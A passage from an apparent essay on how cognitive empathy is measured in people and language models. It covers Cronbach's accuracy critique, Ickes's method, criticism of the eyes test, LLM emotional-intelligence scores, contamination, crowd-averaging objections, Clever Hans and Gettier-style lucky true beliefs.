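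The perceiver could even produce the same guesses without knowing anything about rejected applicants, by asking how he himself would feel and attributing the answer to everybody. Cronbach called this assumed similarity. If the perceiver is typical, he will give the average profile. Assumed similarity is cruder than simulation, in which the perceiver first tries to adopt the target's beliefs and desires. The psychologist David Kenny reanalysed a 2007 study by Alecia Santuzzi in which smokers and non-smokers discussed smoking, and found that people assumed similarity mainly within their own group. The correlation was 0.77 when they judged members of their own group and 0.12 for members of the other group. A test in which students judge students from the same university may therefore reward them for assuming that others are like themselves.

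Cronbach also showed that ignoring differences between people can be a sensible strategy. Suppose a perceiver knows the average rating for a feeling, and his guesses about individuals have a correlation *r* with the true ratings. If his guesses have a standard deviation of *g* and the true ratings have a standard deviation of *t*, his average squared error is *g*² + *t*² − 2*rgt*. Let *t* be 1 and *r* be 0.4, which means he has a weak but real sense of who feels more. His error is 1.2 if his guesses vary as much as the true ratings, and 1 if he guesses the average for everyone. His error is smallest, at 0.84, when his guesses have a standard deviation of 0.4. A perceiver who makes large distinctions on weak evidence can therefore have a larger error than one who guesses the average for everyone, so any perceiver rewarded for small errors has a reason to stay close to the average.

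In data from Cornell University, eight candidates for interviewer jobs interviewed one another and predicted each other's answers to questions such as how much at ease they had felt. Their predictions of which questions would get higher ratings overall correlated with the actual ratings at about 0.7 on average, but their correlations for telling individuals apart were generally low. Cronbach warned against generalising from eight people, but the pattern is what one would expect from his criticism.

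He also questioned Dymond's finding that people who judge others accurately are themselves easy to judge. Someone who uses the rating scale in a typical way will tend both to guess others' ratings well and to be easy to guess. He pointed out that this could happen even if the judge and the person being judged had never met. He recommended that researchers measure the parts of accuracy separately.

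### Why psychologists turned to process

Most psychologists abandoned the subject instead. According to Zaki and Ochsner, neither Cronbach nor his collaborator Nathaniel Gage wanted this, and both hoped that better methods would show where accuracy came from. But the research already had other problems. Psychologists had tried to predict accuracy from factors such as intelligence, number of siblings and aesthetic sensibility, but other studies often failed to reproduce the correlations they found. Psychologists had also assumed that a good judge would read everybody well in every situation. From the late 1960s, Walter Mischel and others argued that people's behaviour depends on their situation as well as their character, which made such a general ability less plausible.

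Studying how people think about others was more rewarding than studying how accurate they are. Researchers could isolate one step in the process, test a simple claim about it and get results that held up. They did not need to know whether the perceiver was right, and many experiments used written stories or cartoons about invented people instead of real targets.

Zaki and Ochsner think that this success had a drawback. People try to understand others accurately, and without a measure of accuracy, researchers cannot tell whether a process helps them do so. Some neuroscientists, for example, have claimed that people understand others mainly by sharing their experiences, citing overlaps in brain activity like the one in the insula. Zaki and Ochsner reply that if a grieving friend smiles while talking about the funeral, sharing what the friend's face expresses will mislead the perceiver, who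 needs to use what he knows about the friend's situation.

In one of their experiments, Zaki and Ochsner showed people emotional expressions together with sentences about what had supposedly happened, such as a happy-looking person whose dog had just died. Brain regions associated with sharing experiences were more active the more people relied on the expression, and regions associated with reasoning about mental states were more active the more they relied on the sentence. The experiment measured which information people used, but it could not measure who was right because the researchers had created the pairings. Zaki and Ochsner argue that if studies also measured accuracy, researchers could find out when a process leads to accurate inferences instead of asking whether it does so in general.

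### Recording real conversations

By the time they wrote, some psychologists had already returned to accuracy. The best-known method comes from William Ickes. His original procedure, published with colleagues in 1990, works as follows:

1. A camera records two people talking, for example in a waiting room.
2. The target watches the recording. Whenever she remembers having had a thought or feeling, she stops it and writes down what it was.
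3. A perceiver watches the same recording, which stops at the same points, and writes down what he thinks the target was thinking or feeling.
4. Independent raters compare each guess with the target's own words and score how similar they are, usually on a three-point scale.

The perceiver may be a stranger or the other person in the conversation. In the second case, each person can be both perceiver and target. Suppose Mara stops the recording when her friend mentions her own starting date, and writes, "I was thinking about having to tell my parents, and I felt ashamed." A perceiver who writes "She is sorry that she isn't the one starting" has partly understood and might get one point out of two, while one who writes "She is happy for her friend" would get none.

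The Stanford Encyclopedia puts typical accuracy in this research at only 25 to 35 per cent. The task is hard because perceivers have no list of answers to choose from and must infer the content of a thought as well as the feeling. The figures therefore do not mean that people are wrong about each other two-thirds of the time in daily life, and they are not comparable with scores on multiple-choice tests, including those that language models have taken.

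Several studies have found that perceivers rely more on what the target says than on her expressions and gestures. Accuracy depends on what people want to know. According to the encyclopedia, accuracy tends to decline over a long marriage, and any advantage women have over men seems to come more from motivation than ability.

Ickes's method tests inferences about a particular person at a particular moment, so knowledge of the average person helps less than it did on Dymond's scale. It still helps somewhat, because a perceiver can often guess what most people would think at that point in a conversation. The method also depends on the honesty and memory of the person being judged. If she does not notice that she is envious, or would rather not write it down, a perceiver who correctly infers her envy gets no credit.

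#### Continuous ratings

In 1992, Robert Levenson and Anna Ruef introduced a different method, which Zaki and others later adopted. The target usually talks on video about an emotional event in her life. She then watches the recording and turns a dial or moves a slider to rate how good or bad she felt from moment to moment, for example from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive). A perceiver watches the same recording and uses the same kind of scale to rate how he thinks she felt. The researchers usually correlate the two series of ratings.

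Suppose Mara rates her feelings over five stretches of a recording as 5, 4, 2, 3 and 6. One perceiver gives 7, 6, 4, 5 and 8. The correlation is 1 because his ratings rise and fall exactly as hers do, even though he thinks she felt two points better throughout than she did. Another perceiver leaves the slider at 4. He is only 1.2 points out on average, but he has missed every change in her feelings, and a correlation can't be calculated because his ratings never vary. Some researchers use the size of the differences instead of the correlation, and by that measure the second perceiver is more accurate. The problem Cronbach identified in comparing ratings across people also arises in comparing them across moments.

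The method yields far more data than a few written guesses, and nobody has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. But a single scale from bad to good cannot distinguish disappointment from shame or anger. A perceiver could track exactly how good or bad Mara felt while wrongly believing that she was frightened.

### Stories and photographs of eyes

Many studies use fixed questions with an answer key because they are quicker. These are often tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and feelings to others. One is the Combined Stories Test, used in *Profiles of theory of mind impairments and personality in clinical and community samples*. Participants read short stories aloud and answer open questions about what the characters believe, want or intend. They can look back at the text. Markers use a scoring grid to give each of 26 answers between 0 and 2 points, for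 a maximum of 52. Other questions, which do not count towards this total, check whether participants understood the story.

Some of the items come from the Hinting Task. *European Psychiatric Association guidance on assessment of cognitive impairment in schizophrenia* describes it as ten short passages in which one character drops a hint and the participant says what the character meant. In a similar item, Mara might say to her friend, "I suppose you'll be too busy for our Thursdays now." A good answer would be that she is afraid of losing the friendship and wants reassurance.

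In the study that used the Combined Stories Test, two markers agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95. This shows that they applied the scoring grid in the same way, but not that the grid is right. Nobody can ask a character in a story what she felt, so the correct answer is whatever the test's designers decided or most readers accept. Such a test can show whether someone understands stories as other people do, but it is less certain whether they would understand a real person.

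#### The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test

In the most widely used test of this kind, the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, participants see 36 black-and-white photographs of people's eyes and choose which of four words best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. The score is the number of correct answers. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025) count more than 1,500 studies that have used the test, in at least 39 languages.

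*It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, a critique in The Transmitter, describes how researchers at the University of Cambridge chose the test's right answers. They took photographs from magazines and chose one "correct" word and three "incorrect" ones for each. They kept the words if at least five of eight judges picked the correct one and no more than two picked the same incorrect one. Otherwise they changed the options and tried again with new judges. They then gave 40 items to 225 people and kept the 36 on which at least half chose the correct word and no more than a quarter chose the same incorrect one. The right answers are therefore based on agreement among observers about words the researchers had picked, and no one asked the people in the photographs what they were feeling.

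The agreement may also be weaker than it looks. People usually get about 70 per cent of the answers right, but when researchers in 2019 asked participants to describe the photographs in their own words, fewer than 10 per cent of the descriptions were close in meaning to the correct answer, and only 40 per cent had the same emotional tone (positive, negative or neutral). In a 2011 study, people who saw one of the photographs without words rated the expression as positive on average. The four options for it are "aghast", "baffled", "distrustful" and "terrified". Many participants choose "distrustful", which is correct according to the key, but they may just be rejecting three worse options.

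Higgins and colleagues examined nine datasets of 558 to 9,267 people each. If the test's 36 items all measure one ability, people who do well on one item should tend to do well on the others. This tendency was weak, with an average correlation between items below 0.15 in seven of the nine datasets. A model with separate abilities for positive, negative and neutral expressions did not fit the results much better than a model with one ability. In all six datasets that recorded which words people chose, at least two items would have failed the test's original rule about incorrect answers. In a Chinese study, more than 60 per cent of participants chose the same "incorrect" word for one photograph, and the researchers changed the answer key to count that word as correct.

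*A multi-site psychometric evaluation of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* (Hafner, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested 640 American students and found that those more familiar with the test's words did better. For a quarter of the photographs, participants thought one of the incorrect words fit about as well as the correct one.

A review by Higgins and others found that 63 per cent of 1,461 studies reported none of the main kinds of evidence that the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test was valid. Murphy and Hall (2024) defended the test, objecting to the review in *How a strong measurement validity review can go astray*. According to the reviewers' reply, *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, Murphy and Hall argued that the review confused poor reporting with poor validity and gave too little weight to how scores relate to things outside the test.

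Some of that outside evidence is substantial. *Assessing social cognition in patients with schizophrenia and healthy controls* combined results from many studies and found average scores of 19.8 for patients and 25.5 for healthy people. But schizophrenia can also affect attention and memory, and people with more schooling scored higher in both groups. *Human brain network for reading the mind from the eyes* reports that the test reliably separates clinical groups from healthy ones but is limited in separating one condition from another. The test evidently measures something that illness can impair, but it is unclear how much of that is the ability to read other people's feelings.

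### How well the tests agree

These methods don't all seem to measure the same ability. In a 2014 study that used both Ickes's method and continuous ratings, the two scores were uncorrelated. The few studies that have compared Ickes's method with common tests of reading expressions and gestures have also found no relation. Someone may notice when Mara's mood drops but be unable to say what she is thinking about, and someone who understands her words may be poor at naming expressions in photographs.

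Some tests agree to a degree. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* cites a correlation of 0.49 between the eyes test and the Short Story Task, in which people read fiction and answer questions about its characters. The two therefore share about a quarter of their variation. Part of this overlap may come from vocabulary, since the same article cites evidence that vocabulary is strongly related to scores on the eyes test.

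People's ratings of their own empathy are a poor substitute for any of these tests. Hafner and colleagues gave their students two questionnaires about cognitive empathy and found a small correlation between one of them and the eyes test. *Development and validation of the Korean version* (Lee, Nam and Hur, 2020) found no significant relation among 200 adults who took the eyes test in Korean, although the work cited in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* reports a moderate one. Research with Ickes's method also suggests that people are poor judges of how well they read others. Mara's friend, for example, may sincerely say that she always knows how other people feel and still wrongly believe that Mara is delighted for her.

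## The outcome-based account of cognitive empathy

People are poor judges of how well they read others, so the best evidence that Mara's friend understands her is that the friend's inferences about her turn out to be right. Defenders of the outcome-based account go further and treat sufficient accuracy as all that cognitive empathy requires. Their argument about machines has three premises and a conclusion:

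1. People credit one another with cognitive empathy because they infer others' feelings accurately.
2. The same standard should apply to any perceiver.
3. Some machines infer feelings as accurately as people who get this credit.
4. So those machines have cognitive empathy.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the second premise. If a person and a machine give the same answers about Mara, anyone who credits only the person with cognitive empathy has to explain why, and repeating that the other is a machine isn't enough.

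The emotion researchers whose tests produced the averages of 81 per cent for models and 56 per cent for people come close to stating this argument openly in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025). They conclude that ChatGPT-4 "at least fulfills the aspect of cognitive empathy", meaning that its responses are consistent with accurate reasoning about emotions and how to manage them. They draw this conclusion even though they list as a limitation that nobody knows how the models reach their answers.

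Other researchers adopt the account through the measures they choose. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) treats cognitive empathy as a model's ability to generate appropriate responses to a user with a given background and emotional experience. *A Multistage Fine-Tuning and Empathy Alignment Approach* cites EmoBench, a set of test questions, as evidence that models approach human performance on some "cognitive empathy tasks". These researchers might not defend the outcome-based account itself, since researchers can use a convenient measure without treating it as a definition.

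In the abstract of their preprint, Oded and colleagues asked whether language models "demonstrate empathic accuracy". In the published abstract, they refer instead to the models' accuracy in "emotional-appraisal" and keep "empathic accuracy" for the human participants. In both versions, they note that empathic accuracy in people is often linked to emotional and motivational processes. A defender of the outcome-based account would prefer the earlier wording, because two perceivers whose answers match the target's feelings equally well are equally accurate.

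### Scores on written tests

In December 2024 and January 2025, Schlegel and colleagues gave five tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations. The human scores came from earlier studies in which the designers tried their tests on groups of 112 to 200 people.

| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Basis of the answer key | Models (%) | People (%) |
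|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | What someone most likely feels, or what caused the feeling | A theory of emotion | 78 | 60 |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (Blends) | The two feelings that a longer story describes | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion | 85 | 67 |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | The most effective action for someone who is upset | Experts' judgement | 78 | 52 |
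| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | Helpful thoughts when one is upset at work | Research on helpful and harmful ways of coping | 86 | 56 |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | How to deal with an upset colleague or client | A theory of conflict management | 75 | 45 |

Only the first two tests in the table are mainly about working out what another person feels. In one question from the test of emotion understanding, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In the regulation test, the test-taker imagines being irritated with her boss and picks the two thoughts she would have, which requires no inference about anyone else's feelings. The models still led clearly on the first two tests, averaging about 82 per cent against 64 per cent for people, and each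 of the six models beat the human average on both. Their lead was 18 points on each of these tests, compared with 26 to 30 points on the other three.

The size of the lead also depends on which people are in the comparison. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave the same test of emotion understanding to 11 models between June and November 2024. They compared the models with 118 psychology students at the University of Sydney, who averaged 71 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the Australian undergraduates in the table. GPT-4o scored 80 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 71, so only GPT-4o was clearly ahead of the Sydney students. Schlegel and colleagues also gave the management test to 97 new adults, who averaged 54 per cent instead of 45.

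#### Cognitive and affective measures

Williams and Rosman also used short stories in which characters misunderstand each other, bluff, tell white lies or try to persuade someone. The test-taker explains in her own words what is going on. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all received the maximum of 4 points in every category, while the best human group, British eight-year-olds, averaged 2.51. All the human groups were children aged 5 to 12. The result shows that the models understand such stories better than young children do, but adults might score as highly as the models.

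Results were more mixed on a test with pictures of people's eyes. GPT-4o averaged 83 per cent and master's students in Milan averaged 67 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged only 40 per cent. GPT-4o identified every sad and surprised expression correctly but only half of the frightened ones, compared with an average of 67 per cent for the students. Williams and Rosman's summary that large language models "consistently outperformed humans" on cognitive empathy is therefore too strong.

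Williams and Rosman measured affective empathy with a questionnaire about people's own emotional reactions to others. The models were told to answer as if assessing their own emotional experiences. GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12, while the psychology students averaged about 44.5. Williams and Rosman conclude that models have high cognitive and low affective empathy, although they acknowledge the weaknesses of self-report measures.

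On the cognitive tests, a model had to get something right about someone else, but on the questionnaire it only had to describe itself. A low score on the questionnaire may reflect how developers trained the model to talk about itself, and a high score would not have shown that it felt anything. The questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that the models lack affective empathy, and the case for their cognitive empathy depends on the cognitive tests.

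### Real speakers, recorded voices and newer models

All those tests use invented characters or photographs. The study by Oded and colleagues comes closer to what the outcome-based account requires, because the speakers were real people describing their own lives. Some of the students had only the transcripts, as the models did, so the two can be compared fairly. The models did at least as well as the students, even when the researchers analysed positive and negative emotions separately. A system that recognised only distress would have failed on the positive emotions. Oded and colleagues infer that words alone can be enough to judge feelings accurately, and that people may not make full use of them.

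Developers have since replaced the models in these studies several times. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* tested a model from 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash, by comparing its ratings of the emotions in 450 utterances from psychotherapy sessions with those of six people. Agreement averaged 0.74 across nine categories of emotion, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It was highest for disgust, enjoyment and anger, which people tend to express in distinctive words, and somewhat lower for anxiety and sadness. The raters were observers, so the result shows that the model judges utterances much as other listeners do. If a client hid her sadness from all six raters, the model could have missed it too without lowering its score.

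Models have done much worse with speech than with written stories. *EmoS* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in speech published in August, reports average scores of 84.8 per cent for people, 54.1 for GPT-4o-Audio and 53.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Random guessing would score about 26 per cent. Both models were more than a year old by then, and newer ones may do better. Still, these scores show that the third premise can be true of a system's answers about written stories but not about voices. If Mara had telephoned her friend instead of writing, these systems might have been much less reliable about her feelings.

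### Whether accuracy is what earns people credit

If a friend correctly says that Mara is disappointed, most people would credit the friend with cognitive empathy without asking how she knew. They may be assuming that she imagined Mara's position or thought about it, since she has a human mind and has probably been disappointed herself. On this view, accuracy is a sign of cognitive empathy in the way that a fever is a sign of infection. It is reliable in familiar cases, but it can also occur without cognitive empathy.

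A defender of the outcome-based account can reply that people still give credit for an answer when they don't know what process produced it. Atkinson's group described SM and AP's ability to recognise fear from bodies as "spared", although the experiments could not show whether the two women used simulation or theorising. This example only partly supports the first premise, because simulation and theorising are both ordinary human ways of understanding someone. The researchers did not have to decide what to say about a person who used neither.

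### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

Before psychologists rely on a test, they check whether people's scores on it correlate with other measures, such as scores on similar tests. A high score then lets them predict more about a person than her ability to answer those particular questions. The same score may not support the same predictions about a machine. In Williams and Rosman's study, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a combination of scores that would be very unusual in a person. It got full marks on the stories about bluffs and white lies but identified only 6 per cent of the happy expressions in the pictures of eyes, compared with an average of 70 per cent for the Milan students.

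According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, researchers have made only superficial changes to human tests when adapting them for models. The survey cites a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues in which GPT-4's answers to psychological questionnaires separated into cognitive and affective empathy much as people's do, though at a lower overall level. A Llama 3 model's answers did not separate this way. The same questionnaire may therefore measure much the same thing in people and one model, but something else in another model.

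A machine's score can also depend on how researchers ask the questions. *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* reports giving GPT-3.5 the test of emotion understanding in three ways: with each question on its own, with the model's previous answers in view, and with the model assessing what the situation meant for the person in it before answering. Performance varied with the method, so each score reflects both the model and how it was questioned.

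Defenders of the outcome-based account can reasonably reply that people also do better with the right instructions, as SM did with faces when researchers told her to look at the eyes. If one test is too narrow, researchers can add others until a high record would be hard to achieve without being accurate in general. Schlegel and colleagues also found some similarity in what models and people find difficult. Across 105 test questions, the proportion of people who answered correctly correlated at 0.46 with the proportion of models that did. The researchers suggest that models and people may use the cues in the text similarly. That is possible, but a hard question may instead give less information, in which case two different methods would both fail on it.

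The defender can also accept that Gemini 1.5 Pro understands characters in written stories but is poor at reading eyes, because cognitive empathy can vary with the person and the kind of evidence. A high score on written stories would then establish accuracy only about such stories, and broader claims about the model would require more tests.

### Whether the models had already seen the answers

If a model's training text includes a test's questions and answers, the model may simply reproduce the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. This is a serious possibility for the tests that Schlegel and colleagues used, because the questions for three of them are available online as supplements to journal articles. Copyright protects the questions for the two Geneva Emotional Competence tests.

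The models led people by 18, 18 and 26 points on the three public tests and by 30 points on each of the copyrighted ones. If they owed their lead mainly to memory, we would expect it to be larger on the public tests. ChatGPT-o1, the best model on the test of emotion understanding, got about 15 per cent of the questions wrong, which also suggests that the models had not simply memorised the answer keys. Neither observation rules out contamination, because the tests differ in difficulty, a model may remember only some answers, and copyrighted questions can still end up in training text.

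Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. They first gave it the original questions and the correct answers to those it had got wrong, and it then wrote new situations, answer options and scoring keys. Human raters did not see 88 per cent of its 105 situations as highly similar to any of the originals. In all, 467 people took an original test and its new version. They averaged 62 per cent on the originals and 63 per cent on ChatGPT-4's versions, and those who did well on one tended to do well on the other, with an average correlation of 0.46.

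ChatGPT-4 could hardly have written new tests that worked this well if it had only memorised existing ones, so the result counts against pure memorisation, but it is weaker evidence than the matching averages suggest. People scored 93 per cent on the new version of the emotion management test and 69 per cent on the original, while on the test of blended feelings they scored 47 per cent on the new version and 68 per cent on the original. These differences largely cancelled out in the overall average. In ChatGPT-4's version of the emotion understanding test, people's answers to different questions were barely correlated. Its internal consistency was 0.11, against 0.41 for the original, on a measure where values near 1 mean that the questions rank people in much the same way. Writing plausible questions about feelings is also a different task from accurately inferring what a real person feels.

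A better safeguard would be to record people like Mara after a model's training has ended, ask them privately what they felt, and keep their answers offline until the model has given its own. The transcripts Oded and colleagues used are probably less exposed than a published test, since what a speaker felt is unlikely to be online with her story.

A defender of the outcome-based account can accept that contamination is a problem and still hold the account. A remembered answer about Alfonso is still correct, but a record of remembered answers gives no reason to expect the model to be right about Mara. The defender will distinguish remembering answers from learning from similar cases. A model whose training text includes hundreds of stories about people who lost a job to a friend has an advantage with Mara, but so does a careers adviser who has met hundreds of such people, and few people would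 say the adviser understands Mara less because of that experience.

### Whose answer counts as correct

On some tests, an answer counts as correct mainly because it matches what most people say. The eyes test works this way, and so, in effect, does the comparison of Gemini 3.5 Flash with six human raters. This gives an advantage to a system trained to predict what people write, even if most people are wrong about what the target feels.

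Answer keys based on theory or expert judgement avoid this problem but can reward textbook knowledge. One question in the test of emotion understanding describes a person who reaches a goal through their own actions. This is close to a definition of pride in the theory behind the test, so a model that has processed psychology textbooks could answer it without considering anyone in particular. Theorising does involve using general knowledge about feelings, as a defender could reply, but theorising about Mara also requires knowledge of Mara, which such a question cannot test.

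Suominen's (2026) master's thesis at the University of Turku, *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels*, used people's reports of their own feelings instead. GPT-4 and 519 people rated how strongly videos and images evoked various emotions, and GPT-4's ratings were very similar to the human ones. GPT-4 had no information about the individual viewers, so it could predict that most people would find a scene frightening but could not tell that a particular viewer was bored. Its success therefore need not involve what Cronbach called differential accuracy.

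Defenders can best reply by again citing the study of real speakers, in which the perceivers had each speaker's own words. Even there, a perceiver can do well by guessing how most people would have felt about the event. To test whether a model does more than this, researchers would need targets who felt something unusual and gave some sign of it. If Mara had written to her sister that she applied only to please her father, a model given both messages should infer that she is relieved. An answer of "disappointed" would show that the model had relied on how rejected applicants usually feel rather than inferring what Mara felt.

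### One model against many people

The psychologist Mark Thornton has a different objection to the claim that machines outdo people. According to the abstract of *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), he was responding to experiments in which language models wrote empathic replies to short emotional passages. Such experiments have had quite consistent results. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), for example, compared replies from three models and from people with a background in psychology to 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. The models' replies received average empathy ratings of 4.14 to 4.20, while the human replies averaged 3.71. The article also cites a combined analysis of 19 results, in which the models' advantage was about half a standard deviation.

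Thornton attributes this advantage over individual people to the wisdom of the crowd. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected several hundred guesses at the weight of an animal at a livestock fair. The guesses varied widely, but their average was very close to the true weight because the high guesses offset the low ones. A language model has learned from the writing of a vast number of people, and Thornton thinks its replies similarly smooth out the faults of individual ones. "We are getting a synthesis of human empathy," he told the Association for Psychological Science.

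Thornton's argument about replies also applies to inferences about feelings. Suppose 200 people take a test of ten questions. On eight questions, 60 per cent choose the correct answer. On the other two, 40 per cent choose the correct answer and 50 per cent choose the same wrong one. The average person scores 56 per cent. A system that always gave the most common answer would get the first eight questions right and the last two wrong, scoring 80 per cent. These scores are almost the same as the averages for people and models in Schlegel and colleagues' study. The example shows that a lead of that size doesn't require any insight that the crowd lacks, though it doesn't show that the models worked in this way.

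The example also shows a limit of pooling people's answers, which removes errors that differ from person to person but keeps the errors that most people share. If most people would take "I mean it" as a sign of envy, a system that followed their judgments would too, however many people it had learned from.

A fair comparison would give the same information to a model and a group of people, then score the model, each person separately and the group's most common answer (or its average, for ratings). If the model beat most individuals but only equalled the group, Thornton's explanation would be enough. If it also beat the group, especially on targets with unusual feelings, its lead would need another explanation. It would also help to include people who know the target. Participants in these studies are mostly strangers to the people or characters they judge, whereas in ordinary life people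 often get credit for understanding someone they have known for years.

A defender of the outcome-based account can accept nearly all of this. The third premise requires machines to be as accurate as people who get credit for cognitive empathy, and getting its accuracy from a crowd doesn't make a machine less accurate. People also learn about feelings from others, through conversation, novels and professional training. Moreover, the visitors to the fair had all seen the animal, whereas no crowd has read Mara's message. A model therefore has to work out what people would say about a case none of them has considered, and doing this well across many new cases is a considerable achievement.

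Suominen also found that GPT-4's ratings became more accurate when he averaged several independent ones for the same film or image. This complicates the comparison with a crowd, because a single rating must contain errors of its own and so cannot simply be the crowd's average. Thornton's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust claims that machines understand feelings better than people do, but it leaves open whether machines understand feelings well enough to count as having cognitive empathy.

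### The verdict on Mara

On the outcome-based account, "disappointed" is a correct answer about Mara and counts in the system's favour, whatever produced it. The system may have estimated what the job meant to her, followed what most people would say, or relied on a learned association between the word and losing a job to a friend. It gets the same credit in each case, as would a colleague who gave the same answer after imagining himself in her place. The credit is partial because the answer is incomplete.

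A defender of the outcome-based account would want many more correct answers before saying that the system has cognitive empathy. The number of answers and the variety of people required depend on how reliable an accurate perceiver has to be. But the answer about Mara counts as one of the correct answers even if the system picked the right word at random from a list of feelings.

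## Lucky guesses and right answers for the wrong reasons

A system that picks "disappointed" at random from a list of feelings is right about Mara by luck. Few people would say it understands her, and it would probably be wrong if someone asked it again. But a system can give the same right answer every time for a reason that has little to do with what she feels.

### Three systems that answer "disappointed"

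Suppose that three simple programs all say that Mara is disappointed.

The random picker draws one word from a list of ten feelings, whatever message it receives, so any right answer is luck. Given Mara's message again, it would draw a different word nine times out of ten.

The competition rule gives the answer "disappointed" for everyone who has lost a competition, so its answer about Mara involves no chance. The answer is correct by luck, because Mara happens to feel the way people typically do when they lose. If she had been relieved to be turned down, the rule would have given the same answer and been wrong.

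The word spotter learned from messages that people had labelled with feelings. Many of these messages used "mean" to say "unkind", as in "my boss was mean to me again", and had negative labels, most often "disappointed". The program now gives that answer whenever it finds the word. Mara used "mean" as a verb, so the answer was right only because of her choice of words. "Congratulations, truly" would have expressed the same mixture of feelings without triggering that answer. The program would also call the friend disappointed if she wrote, "I got it! I mean, wow."

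### What guessing can achieve

On the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, with its 36 questions and four options each, someone who guesses can expect 36 × ¼ = 9 correct answers. The probability of getting exactly *k* answers right is

C(36, *k*) × (¼)^*k* × (¾)^(36 − *k*),

where C(36, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* questions are the correct ones. Adding up this probability for every score from 14 to 36 gives about 0.046. Of 1,000 guessers, about 46 would therefore score 14 or more. For 13 or more the probability is 0.092, so 14 is the lowest score that counts as better than chance by the usual 5 per cent standard.

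If 1,000 guessers took the test, about 46 would score at least 14 by luck. A researcher who kept only those 46 might credit them with a slight talent for reading eyes, but if they took the test again, only about two would reach 14. Even with 20 guessers, the probability that at least one reaches 14 is about 61 per cent, so a single good score is weak evidence of skill if the researcher tried many systems and reported the best. The chance of reaching a score by guessing falls quickly as the score rises. People usually get about 25 of the 36 answers right, and only about one guesser in 38 million would do that well.

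A long record therefore rules out the random picker but not the competition rule. On the test of a hundred messages from people who lost a job to a friend, eighty of whom were mostly disappointed, the random picker would get about 10 answers right and the competition rule 80. On another hundred messages from similar people, the rule would again get about 80 right. Repeating a test exposes lucky guessing, but it makes a stable shortcut look increasingly like an ability. The word spotter could do well as long as the unhappy messages on the test happened to contain "mean" more often than the happy ones.

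### Clever Hans

The best-known example of such a record is that of Hans, a horse that many people in Germany in 1904 believed could read, do sums, name musical notes and tell the date. He answered mostly by tapping his hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing him with some questions whose answers the questioner knew and others whose answers nobody present knew. For the sums, Hans's owner, a Mr von Osten, whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total.

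| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among several placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans was evidently getting the answers from the questioner. To find out how, Pfungst put large blinders on him. Hans was right in 89 per cent of 56 trials when he could see the questioner, but in only 6 per cent of 35 trials when he could not. Pfungst then noticed that people bent their heads slightly forward after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. By making this movement on purpose, Pfungst could get Hans to give any answer he liked. Onlookers who did not know about the movement never saw him make it, however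 closely they watched.

Earlier tests had misled people because they did not fully remove the cue. When Hans wore a smaller pair of blinders, observers could not tell in about a third of the trials whether he had peered round the edge, and he was right in 72 per cent of these doubtful trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see, which made it look as if Hans could answer without seeing.

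Hans was very good at detecting small movements of the head, and this skill made him right nearly every time, as long as the questioner knew the answer. Thousands more questions of that kind would only have improved his reputation. Pfungst needed questions for which the head movements would not lead Hans to the right answer.

Something similar could happen when people test AI systems. A tester who knows how Mara feels might ask, "What is Mara trying to hide?", which suggests that the congratulations conceal another feeling. It would be safer for someone who does not know how Mara feels to write the question.

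### True beliefs that fall short of knowledge

Philosophers mainly treat right answers of this kind as a problem about knowledge. Their arguments are about beliefs, but they apply to the three systems if we count each system's answer as its belief about Mara.

Many philosophers once held that knowledge is justified true belief. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) gave two counterexamples. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith himself will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good evidence for it, but it isn't knowledge.

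The word spotter could put its user in Smith's position. Suppose Mara's friend trusts the program because it did very well on a long test. The friend then has a good reason to believe that Mara is disappointed, and Mara is, but the program was right only because it confused two senses of a word. The friend's evidence is unconnected to Mara's feelings, just as Smith's coin count was unconnected to the coins in his own pocket. The random picker does not fit this pattern because it has no evidence for its answer. The competition rule has some evidence, since most losers are disappointed.

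#### Pritchard on beliefs that could easily have been false

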